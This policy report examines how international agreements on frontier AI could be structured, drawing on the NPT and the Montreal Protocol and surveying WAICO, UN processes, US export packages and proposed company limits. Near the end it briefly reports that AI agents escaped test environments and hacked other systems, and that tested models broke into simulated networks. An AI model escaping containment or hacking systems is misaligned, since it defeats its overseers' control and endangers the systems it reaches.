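Scher and colleagues want every country to join eventually, but they would put the United States and China in charge at first. They argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer governments have to approve each change, and that these two have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else. Barrett's work gives some support to starting with two. Two states can each respond directly if the other cheats, but full cooperation may be impossible to sustain among three or more states that can renegotiate.

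MIRI concludes that the agreement could work without universal membership, partly because of the chip supply chain. If Taiwan and the Netherlands are members, outsiders cannot make advanced AI chips, and those they already own will wear out or become obsolete.

The plan would still need two rivals to trust each other. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares it to wartime pacts such as Britain's alliance with the Soviet Union and the truce in which China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. These cases show that enemies can make great sacrifices to cooperate when they see a common threat. But the Japanese army was already in China, whereas governments disagree about whether superintelligence is a threat. The Nationalists and Communists also resumed their civil war after Japan surrendered.

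The main objection to a club is that outsiders would soon catch up. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an American-Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The club would then have to impose its limits on states that had no part in setting them. MIRI's *Summary* says the draft recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities that are developing superintelligence, if other methods fail. The restrictions could last for decades. A government outside the club that expected to stay dependent would have reason to hide chips while it still could.

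### A wide bargain with benefit sharing

Benefit sharing means giving countries without frontier AI access to the technology, to the resources for building it, or to the income it earns. Stauffacher argues that most nations will reject binding rules on extreme risks unless the same deal includes access. He models the deal on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure could endanger the whole system and left most other banking rules to each country. A treaty this narrow requires little of a dependent state, and the access gives it a reason to sign.

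A wide bargain on AI would depend on the producers keeping their promise. Barrett found a similar weakness in the ozone agreement, where payments to poor countries mainly turned the problem into one of getting rich countries to pay.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing resources, money, and access to models. How well each suits a safety agreement depends on whether the producer can take it back, whether it spreads dangerous capability, and whether it helps a country build AI of its own.

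| What producers share | Can they take it back? | Risk of spreading dangerous capability | Help with building AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the recipient's country | Partly, by refusing repairs and replacements | High if there are enough for large training runs | Large |
| Model weights | No | High for a frontier model, lower for an older one | Some |
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | Yes, within hours | Fairly low if safeguards hold | Little |
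| Money or shares in AI companies | Future payments, yes; shares, only by freezing or seizing them | Low | Depends how the country spends it |

The benefits a dependent state can most count on keeping are often the ones that worry safety researchers most. Nobody can take back the weights of a frontier model once they are shared, which makes them a strong guarantee but also dangerous to share. Access through a developer's servers is much safer but the easiest to withdraw. Shares in AI companies, or the weights of somewhat older models, look like the best compromises, though neither gives a country the newest AI. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to handle this conflict by planning technology transfer, redistribution and controls on dangerous capabilities together.

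Dennis and colleagues raise other doubts about benefit sharing. It could make competition between developers more intense and less safe, and it may be unnecessary if markets spread AI widely anyway. Powerful states could also use it to pressure weaker ones.

Other critics think benefit-sharing would entrench dependence. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that similar schemes in global health and space rarely changed who held power, and that the United States could use AI benefits to strengthen its position. They suggest that a country with a large market, such as India, could demand better terms, including the means to develop frontier AI at home. Those terms would meet their objection but create another potential competitor for the agreement to restrain.

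Open models do not end dependence, because many developers lack the hardware to adapt them. According to a Brookings essay on AI safety research in Africa, one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, cost the equivalent of 75% of a year's income per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal, and only 1% of the African data scientists in one survey had such processors on site. The essay suggests that African governments should negotiate for model access within multilateral agreements.

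A government might be right to accept a deal that deepens its dependence. In the earlier example, giving up a programme worth 60 for access worth 42 was a bad trade, but most countries have no such programme to give up. For them, even unreliable access is worth having, as long as the hospitals and ministries that come to rely on it keep a fallback.

### A coalition of middle powers

Under the third proposal, middle powers would form a bloc and put pressure on the producers from outside, without waiting for them to agree. Its supporters want this pressure for two quite different purposes.

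In a 2026 essay, Forethought advises middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States stay ahead of China, and to insist on continued access to American frontier AI in return. To hold the United States to the bargain, they would host data centres, invest in AI companies and be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later, they might demand a way to disable American data centres if Washington withdrew access. This would directly address Fearon's problem by giving the weaker side a punishment that still works after the stronger side has pulled ahead, but it is hard to imagine Washington agreeing to it. Chipmakers in these countries also rely on American parts and software, which weakens the threat to supply China. Forethought admits that a world with several strong powers could be more prone to war and reckless competition.

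Campaigners against superintelligence want middle powers to stop it from being built. They have drafted a treaty that would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would restrict AI-related trade with outsiders and jointly increase the penalties as a country's research became more dangerous, up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right to use force in self-defence. The European Union and Japan could roughly meet the output condition by themselves, but they have only about 7% of the world's population. The coalition would probably need India or several other populous countries, whose governments would want to know what they would get in return.

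The best argument for such a coalition comes from Barrett's work on trade sanctions. If members penalise outsiders, each new member makes staying outside more expensive, and past a certain size everyone prefers to join. Suppose joining costs a country 6 a year, and staying outside costs it 20 multiplied by the coalition's share of world trade. If the coalition has 20% of trade, staying outside costs 4, so the country stays out. At 40% it costs 8, so the country joins. Until the coalition reaches 30%, where the two costs are equal, its members have to join out of conviction, and the United States could offer them separate deals or threaten them one by one.

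A producer would make the same calculation with much larger numbers. In this example, even a coalition of every other country could impose trade penalties of no more than 20. If the US or Chinese government thought that superintelligence was close and worth more than that, the penalties would not deter it.

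## What earlier bargains over dangerous technology show

Almost every state has joined two treaties that limit technologies only some states could make. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 restricts nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Both treaties offered poorer countries something in return, but they differed in who had to act first. Under the NPT, the weaker states gave up the weapons immediately and the stronger ones promised to disarm later, whereas the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to make their cuts first.

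### The nuclear bargain

Ireland and others had called for a treaty since the 1950s, but the United States and the Soviet Union began drafting one only in the mid-1960s, according to Gibbons (2021). Three articles in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the official text, set out the exchange:

- **Article II:** states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them.
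- **Article IV:** every member keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that can help others develop it should do so.
- **Article VI:** every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming.

The treaty recognises only five states as nuclear powers, those that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Other members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material.

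The stronger states have only partly kept their side of the bargain. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but no recognised nuclear power has disarmed. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, notes that this failure to disarm has caused trouble at every conference to review the treaty. Technology also became harder to get after many states had joined. In the 1970s the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sales, and in 2004 President George W. Bush asked its members to stop selling equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel to any state that didn't already have it. The group could not agree on this, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017).

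India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel has an undeclared arsenal and hostile neighbours, while Pakistan would not give up a weapon that India might build. North Korea joined, then withdrew in 2003.

India complained that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was discriminatory. China had tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, so the treaty's 1967 cut-off made China a legitimate nuclear power and excluded India. Indian diplomats also objected that the treaty stopped new countries from arming but let the existing powers build more weapons. After India's tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". India had its own reasons to want a bomb, but the charge has some force. In an H-Diplo/ISSF review forum, the historian Jayita Sarkar asks why Chinese and Indian tests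 alarmed American officials so much more than British and French ones.

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its usual rules, so India could buy foreign reactors and fuel without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries had agreed to go without nuclear weapons in return for the same access.

### Why so many states accepted

Verdier explains the membership with a model in which a state joins if

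a + d ≥ z − c

Here z is how much a state stands to gain over a rival by having the weapons, c is the cost of building them, a is the reward for joining and d is the penalty for staying out. Suppose there are no penalties (d = 0), 100 states need a reward (a) of 1, and five need a reward of 7. A single treaty that gave every state the same reward would have to offer 7 to all 105, at a cost of 735. Offering 1 to the 100 states and 7 to the other five would cost 135, plus the extra work of negotiating separately.

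The superpowers did something similar. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco joined quickly because they were at peace with their neighbours and wanted fuel for research reactors. The superpowers gave more reluctant countries security guarantees or threatened them. In the 1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, a bomb material, from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor then under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country, and the deal collapsed. Taiwan had a similar experience. Both countries therefore stayed dependent on others for nuclear technology while they were catching up in electronics.

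Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, put more weight on cooperation between the superpowers. Some scholars describe the NPT as a grand bargain that most states wanted, others as a cartel that the strong imposed. Coe and Vaynman's model combines these views. In it, the superpowers could manage to coerce a few states only because most complied willingly, and they worked together so that neither could exploit the other's restraint. Coe and Vaynman support this with records of the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, an effect that earlier studies had doubted.

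They trace this cooperation to the trouble that France and China caused their allies after getting the bomb. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017). He thinks that the Soviet Union worried more about West Germany, and that the United States changed course once Soviet missiles could reach American territory. In the same forum, Julia Macdonald asks whether rising powers such as China would cooperate with Washington as the Soviet Union did.

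*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues that without a cartel to restrain suppliers, more of them enter the market and compete. In January 2026, the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, warned of a three-way arms race that could push other states to build weapons, though it thinks the superpowers still have good reason to cooperate. In AI, American and Chinese developers compete for foreign customers, and their governments have agreed to talk but have not agreed to restrict sales together.

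### Did sharing nuclear technology spread the bomb?

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on the idea that suppliers can share nuclear energy without spreading weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this with more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Fuhrmann found a higher risk even from help that looks harmless, such as training scientists.

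In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help. They linked the programme's help with the fuel cycle (making, enriching and reprocessing reactor fuel) to a higher chance of nuclear weapons programmes. This is awkward for the IAEA because it also runs nuclear inspections.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) reached a different conclusion by looking at power reactors instead of agreements. Twenty-eight countries with nuclear energy programmes never pursued weapons. The table gives the chance that a country started a weapons programme in any one year between 1954 and 2000.

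| What counts as an energy programme | Countries without one | Countries with one |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor in operation | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| A reactor in operation or under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |

Over 30 years, the figures in the second row would add up to about 6% and 14%. But the 14% is based on only about four countries, including Iran, which had suspended work on its reactor when it began its weapons programme. After Miller controlled for income and industrial capacity, countries with energy programmes had about 40% higher odds of seeking weapons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. There are too few cases to rule out a moderate effect of energy programmes.

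The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Some governments may also have sought agreements because they were already thinking about a bomb, in which case the agreements would be a result of that interest as well as a cause of it.

Miller argues that the link is weak because energy programmes attract inspectors and spies, and make sanctions more painful. In 2017, 31 countries ran nuclear power plants, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that relied on imported fuel could lose much of its electricity if suppliers caught it making a bomb. Hymans (2011) goes further and argues that civilian help often makes poorer countries less able to build weapons.

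These findings fit together reasonably well if the type of help matters more than the amount. Reactors that need imported fuel build a country's skills but give suppliers leverage over it, while enrichment and reprocessing equipment builds skills and removes that leverage. A dependent state has good reason to dislike relying on imported fuel, because the supplier can also use its leverage in disputes unrelated to weapons.

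### The ozone bargain

The Montreal Protocol dealt mainly with chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. They tightened this limit several times, and rich countries had to stop nearly all production by 1996.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year got a ten-year delay before the limits took effect. In the meantime, they could increase their use up to that level, which let them expand refrigeration. They had until 2010 to phase out CFCs completely.

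China and India thought this was too little. They wanted money and technology, and could have produced enough CFCs to undo much of what rich countries achieved. In June 1990 members met in London and created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to substitutes. It had $240 million for its first three years, of which $80 million depended on China and India joining. Contributions had passed $4 billion by 2019, and governments agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Developing countries hold half of the 14 seats on the committee that runs the Fund, and a vote passes only with a majority of both developing and rich countries, so rich countries cannot decide alone.

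The treaty also restricted trade with outsiders. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports of refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. An outsider could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

| Date | What happened | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| January 1989 | The treaty took effect, with the delay and trade limits already in the text | About 30, including the European Community |
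| June 1990 | Members agreed to create the Fund | China and India still outside |
| 1991–1992 | The Fund began work and the export ban approached | China, India and South Korea joined |
| End of 1995 | Rich countries were about to end CFC production | About 150 |
| 2009 | The last United Nations member joined | 196 |

China and India very probably joined because of the Fund, since both had made money a condition. The delay cannot explain their decision, because it was on offer from the start. Trade seems to have mattered more to countries that exported manufactured goods. South Korea worried about its sales of refrigerators and cars. Taiwan could not join because it is not a member of the United Nations, and it received no money from the Fund, but it followed the limits to protect its exports. Most other developing countries faced the penalty and were offered the payment at about the same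 time, so we can't tell from their dates of joining which persuaded them.

Both tools worked partly because the big producers already wanted to stop. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion in the long run and bring over $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, was also developing substitutes to sell. Barrett regards the trade limits as essential to the treaty, but they would have been a weak threat if the United States had stayed out of it.

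### Sharing technology or paying for restraint

The Fund paid for both new equipment and closures. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to shut down CFC production over about a decade. It released the money in instalments as auditors confirmed each year's cuts, so neither side had to trust the other with the whole sum.

Sharing the most valuable technology was harder. Members promised to transfer substitutes on "fair and most favourable conditions", but private companies owned the patents and the know-how. When the Indian company SRF wanted to make HFC-134a, a leading substitute for CFCs in refrigerators, a Western producer reportedly asked for $25 million for the technology. SRF eventually developed its own process. The Fund could help factories buy new machines, but it couldn't force companies like DuPont to train their competitors. Any AI agreement that promises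 technology from private developers will face the same problem unless governments buy the technology or require its transfer.

Payments can also reward the wrong behaviour. Under a separate climate scheme, chemical plants in China and India earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that they produced as waste. The credits were worth so much that some plants had a reason to make more of the gas just to destroy it. A fund that paid countries to close large AI projects could likewise encourage them to start projects so that they could be paid to close them.

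The Carnegie Endowment has considered the idea of paying states to give up nuclear enrichment and reprocessing. This would avoid spreading the riskiest technology, but it would leave those states reliant on foreign fuel and promised payments.

Ukraine's disarmament shows why it matters whether a state receives goods or promises in return for giving up a technology. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads in 1991 and gave them up over the next five years. In return it received reactor fuel, money to dismantle missiles, and assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its borders. Ukraine used the fuel and the money, but Russia broke its assurance by seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full invasion in 2022. Moscow had kept the launch codes, so Ukraine might never have had a usable arsenal. Still, a government asked to close its AI programme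 in return for future access will probably think of Ukraine before it thinks of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting refrigerants.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

| | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see the activity? | Reactors, yes; enrichment, often not | Yes, in the air | Large data centres, yes; research and small projects, mostly not |
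| Is there a substitute? | Alliances, for some states | Yes, for nearly every use | Older models for much ordinary work, but not for a lead over rivals |
| What does a state give up? | A weapon most states did not seek | A cheap chemical | Possibly a large part of future growth and military power |
| How easily can others copy it? | With difficulty, over years | Fairly easily for CFCs, less so for some substitutes | Very easily once someone has the weights; training is harder but getting cheaper |

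Inspectors could detect today's largest AI training runs more easily than many nuclear projects, because a cluster of 100,000 chips needs a large building and a lot of electricity. But watching only the obvious route is dangerous, as Iraq's nuclear programme showed. In 1983 the CIA judged that an Iraqi bomb would depend on getting a large reactor from abroad. Iraq instead enriched uranium in secret, and may have been only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War began. Miller notes that most countries that independently developed gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, did so undetected. Distilling a strong model on a modest number of chips could become a similar way around controls on large data centres.

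Violations of the ozone treaty are much easier to detect than secret AI training runs, because air samples can reveal banned emissions but not a training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since 2012. Using data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted.

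Refrigerator makers had little reason to cheat once they had switched from CFCs, because the substitute kept food just as cold. Nuclear suppliers can sell reactor fuel that is unsuitable for a bomb. An older AI model would be good enough for translation, but not for network defence. There, the useful capability may also be the dangerous one, since a model that finds flaws in software helps people both to repair it and to break into it.

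The ozone treaty's delayed schedule for developing countries transfers badly to AI for a related reason. Ozone damage built up from every country's emissions, and developing countries produced a small share, so giving them ten more years to comply did limited harm. If a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, a ten-year exemption for developing countries would encourage developers to build it there. A delay could still suit rules that cause only local damage when broken, such as standards for testing medical models.

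Under Verdier's condition, AI could make restraint more expensive over time. Suppose a dangerous capability is worth 10 to a state and costs 9 to build. A reward of 1 is then enough to make the state give it up. If the cost falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate for computing, it drops to 1 after two years and the state needs a reward of 9. Nuclear weapons still require uranium or plutonium that is hard to make, so the cost of cheating on the NPT has stayed fairly high for more than half a century.

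Copying also weakens the leverage that Miller found nuclear suppliers have over buyers. A reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, so a supplier can keep checking how the buyer behaves. Closed models and replacement chips give their suppliers similar leverage, but open-weight models do not. Producers that want to use dependence to enforce an agreement would therefore have an incentive to restrict open models, which would remove many countries' only fallback.

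The draft treaty from MIRI would cap training everywhere, including in the United States and China, which avoids part of India's complaint against the NPT. An agreement that let those two countries keep advancing while others stopped would repeat the NPT's inequality in a technology with many more civilian uses. The ozone treaty suggests a better sequence, in which the leading states accept verified limits first and other states' obligations begin as the promised access or money arrives. The United States and China would find this much harder to accept than governments found giving up CFCs, because the limits would apply to the technology in which they most want to lead.

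## What governments and companies now offer states outside the frontier

No government has yet offered states outside the frontier a bargain in that order, but China, the United States, the United Nations and several companies offer them memberships, training places, loans and talks. Four questions help compare these offers: whether the supplier can withdraw access at will, whether anyone makes a binding commitment on safety, whether outsiders can check that the commitment is kept, and whether dependent states have a vote.

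### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. Eight more countries, including Viet Nam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported that by November the ministry counted 38 founding members.

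*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 of WAICO's members, which together have roughly 40% of the world's population. The list includes Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia, but not India, Nigeria, Chile or any member of the European Union.

The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first to do so, and the organisation then still needed two more ratifications before it could legally begin work.

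Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, analysed the WAICO agreement article by article. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. The organisation is meant to match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, help members build skills, coordinate standards and encourage open-source development. None of these functions obliges China to supply models, chips or computing time to anyone. Members must pay annual contributions and can leave with a year's notice.

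Dependent states do get a vote. A Council of all the members takes decisions by consensus or, if that fails, by two thirds of those present and voting. At least two thirds of the members must attend. If all 38 founding members ratify, 26 make a quorum and 18 of those 26 could carry a decision over China's objection. (Magliveras worries more about the beginning, when two of three members would be enough for a meeting.)

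The votes may give members little power, because the Council controls only the organisation's own programme. It cannot make Alibaba publish its next model or admit inspectors to a data centre. Money could also matter more than votes. Members pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which has a special class for the poorest countries, but the Council may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals. If China and its AI companies provide most of the funding, other members will probably hesitate to outvote China.

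China's most durable offer is training, because nobody can withdraw a skill once it has been learned. China promised 5,000 places for people from developing countries, according to Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. If all the places went to the other founding members, each country would get about 135. But the Taiwanese engineers who trained at RCA had a factory to run when they got home. Someone who learns to train models in Shanghai and returns to a country without a suitable computer will probably emigrate or install Chinese products.

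Three specialists disagree about WAICO's purpose in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, sees WAICO as a way to make state control of information look normal. Veronika Blablová, of CEIAS, thinks it mostly relabels help that China already gave country by country. She expects Chinese standards to spread more through installed models than through documents. Her reading fits the WAICO agreement better, since the agreement contains few rules that could spread.

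Blablová also thinks US policy changes on foreign access to Anthropic's models may make China look like the steadier partner. On safety, she cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. WAICO could help by testing the models its members install, but nobody has announced such a programme.

Open-weight models remain the safest form of AI access that China offers, and any country can download them without joining WAICO. The economist Alicia García Herrero doubts that their developers can afford to keep improving them. Nobody can charge much for a model that anyone can run, so the companies that Beijing relies on may run short of money. WAICO membership gives a country no claim on these companies if they stop improving their models.

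### The United Nations and the New Delhi summit

At the launch of WAICO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325 (2025) had already created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals, and a yearly Global Dialogue at which governments discuss AI. The panel reports on the evidence without prescribing policy. Neither the panel's remit nor the Dialogue's includes military AI.

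In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Dependent states can therefore easily outvote the United States at the UN, but they gained no limits on what American companies may build. Magliveras notes that these UN processes cannot produce binding law and that no government is discussing a UN treaty to regulate AI.

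At the first Dialogue, in July 2026, the United States and China each pitched their approach to dependent states. The United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, and China presented its cheap open models as a public good, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

The panel could still help governments that have few AI experts. A state's willingness to accept limits depends on how dangerous it thinks frontier AI is, and most of its information about that comes from companies or the two producer states. The Montreal Protocol had similar panels, whose findings helped persuade governments to tighten the limits on CFCs. There are no agreed limits on frontier AI yet, so the panel's reports will matter most if governments negotiate them.

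India hosted the fourth in a series of AI summits in New Delhi in February 2026. About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including China and the United States. The United States had refused to sign the declaration at the previous summit, in Paris. An accompanying charter on spreading AI more widely calls for governments to improve access to computing, data and models. Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets how much anyone should provide.

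In New Delhi, AI companies also promised to share combined statistics on how people use their models and to test those models in more languages and settings. This responds to Okolo and Raji's complaint about neglected languages and societies. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies had made a harder promise not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. However, they set the thresholds themselves, and no outsider could enforce the promise. Over two years, the summits' focus shifted from danger towards access, but neither kind of promise became binding.

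### What the United States offers

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or farming. They name the countries each package is for and who would build, own and operate the data centres. The government backs the packages it prefers with loans, guarantees, investment or insurance against political risk. One stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI developed by America's adversaries.

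For the buyer, the most important term in such a contract is probably who owns the data centre. If a local company owns and runs it, the chips keep working after a dispute with the US government, although repairs and replacements may stop. American ownership gives the buyer little more security than renting a model over the internet.

The obligations in these packages fall on the buyer. Packages must comply with American export controls, which the United States can change without the buyer's consent, as it did in November for data centres that serve Chinese companies. American officials can check what a buyer does with the chips, but the buyer gets no matching right to check whether the models in the package are safe.

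At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced that American AI packages could include leading AI companies from the partner countries. This resembles the alliance Evans described in Brazil, and could give a few countries the local engineers and suppliers they lack. How much these local companies learn will depend on whether they help build the system or only resell it. Kratsios also said that his government rejected global governance of AI, so a country that wants a say has to negotiate for it in each contract.

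**Restricted models.** Early access to models with dangerous skills, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, is valuable to the foreign organisations that get it. But the developer can end that access, and the June order showed that Washington can too. The press named only India and six rich countries as getting Mythos Preview. A hospital network in Ghana faces the same attackers with less money for defence.

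Some governments get special access to frontier models for testing. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It had tested them with their safeguards off, which no ordinary customer can do. Britain therefore knows a good deal about the dangers of models it cannot build. But the institute relies on developers' cooperation and has no power to stop a release.

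Ten members founded an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. Kenya was the only African founder, and it has since signed the WAICO agreement as well. Members can take part in joint tests and learn the methods, which would help prepare them to inspect compliance with a safety agreement, but membership does not entitle Kenya to test new American models.

The European Union has used its market to get more than this. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models sold in the EU, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The EU therefore has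 binding safety rules and an inspector, even though most of its members have no frontier developers. Few other governments have a large enough market to copy these rules, because a developer facing a fine in a small country could leave. The rules also don't give Europeans a right to use the models, and countries outside the EU have no vote on them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The talks between the two producer states concern accidents and misunderstandings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion when he proposed the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

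Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the governments would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that there was no commitment to slow development. As of 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

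After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced one substantive agreement between Trump and Xi, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also very hard to verify, because a rival cannot easily tell whether an officer weighed up a target or approved the software's choice in two seconds.

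Other states have no role in any of this, even though an escaped AI agent could cause damage in a third country. Governments set a precedent for including them in 1986, when they agreed after the Chernobyl accident to notify any country that a nuclear accident might affect. A similar duty for AI would be a small burden on the producers and would give dependent states warnings they cannot get by buying a model. Shared testing methods would also help these states if the United States and China published what they exchanged.

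### Limits that companies would set for themselves

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

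The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2, so a lower score is better. The measure is practical for a treaty in some ways, because an inspector could run the test quickly on fresh text without deciding which of many possible skills to examine.

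Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could alter a model to give the right token a probability of 30% instead of 50% and spread the rest over worse guesses. Perplexity would rise from 2 to about 3.3, which would make the model look weaker, but the model could give exactly the same answers if the right token still ranked first.

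Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at breaking into networks, for example, without making it better at predicting text. An inspector would therefore also need to test dangerous skills directly, and to know that the developer had handed over its best model.

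The proposed agreement is among developers, so other governments would have no part in setting the limits or judging the safeguards. They would still benefit from a lower risk of disaster. But as with a small club of states, followers that had not accepted the limits would soon catch up and could exceed them. National testing institutes could give outside governments a role, since a developer's rivals are poor judges of whether its safeguards are adequate.

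American competition law is an obstacle even to a purely private deal. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Public statements alone are weak evidence of a conspiracy, because competitors can say similar things without agreeing to anything. If the companies signed an agreement limiting how good their products could become, it would be much easier to challenge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

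Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Legal limits imposed by a government would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other.

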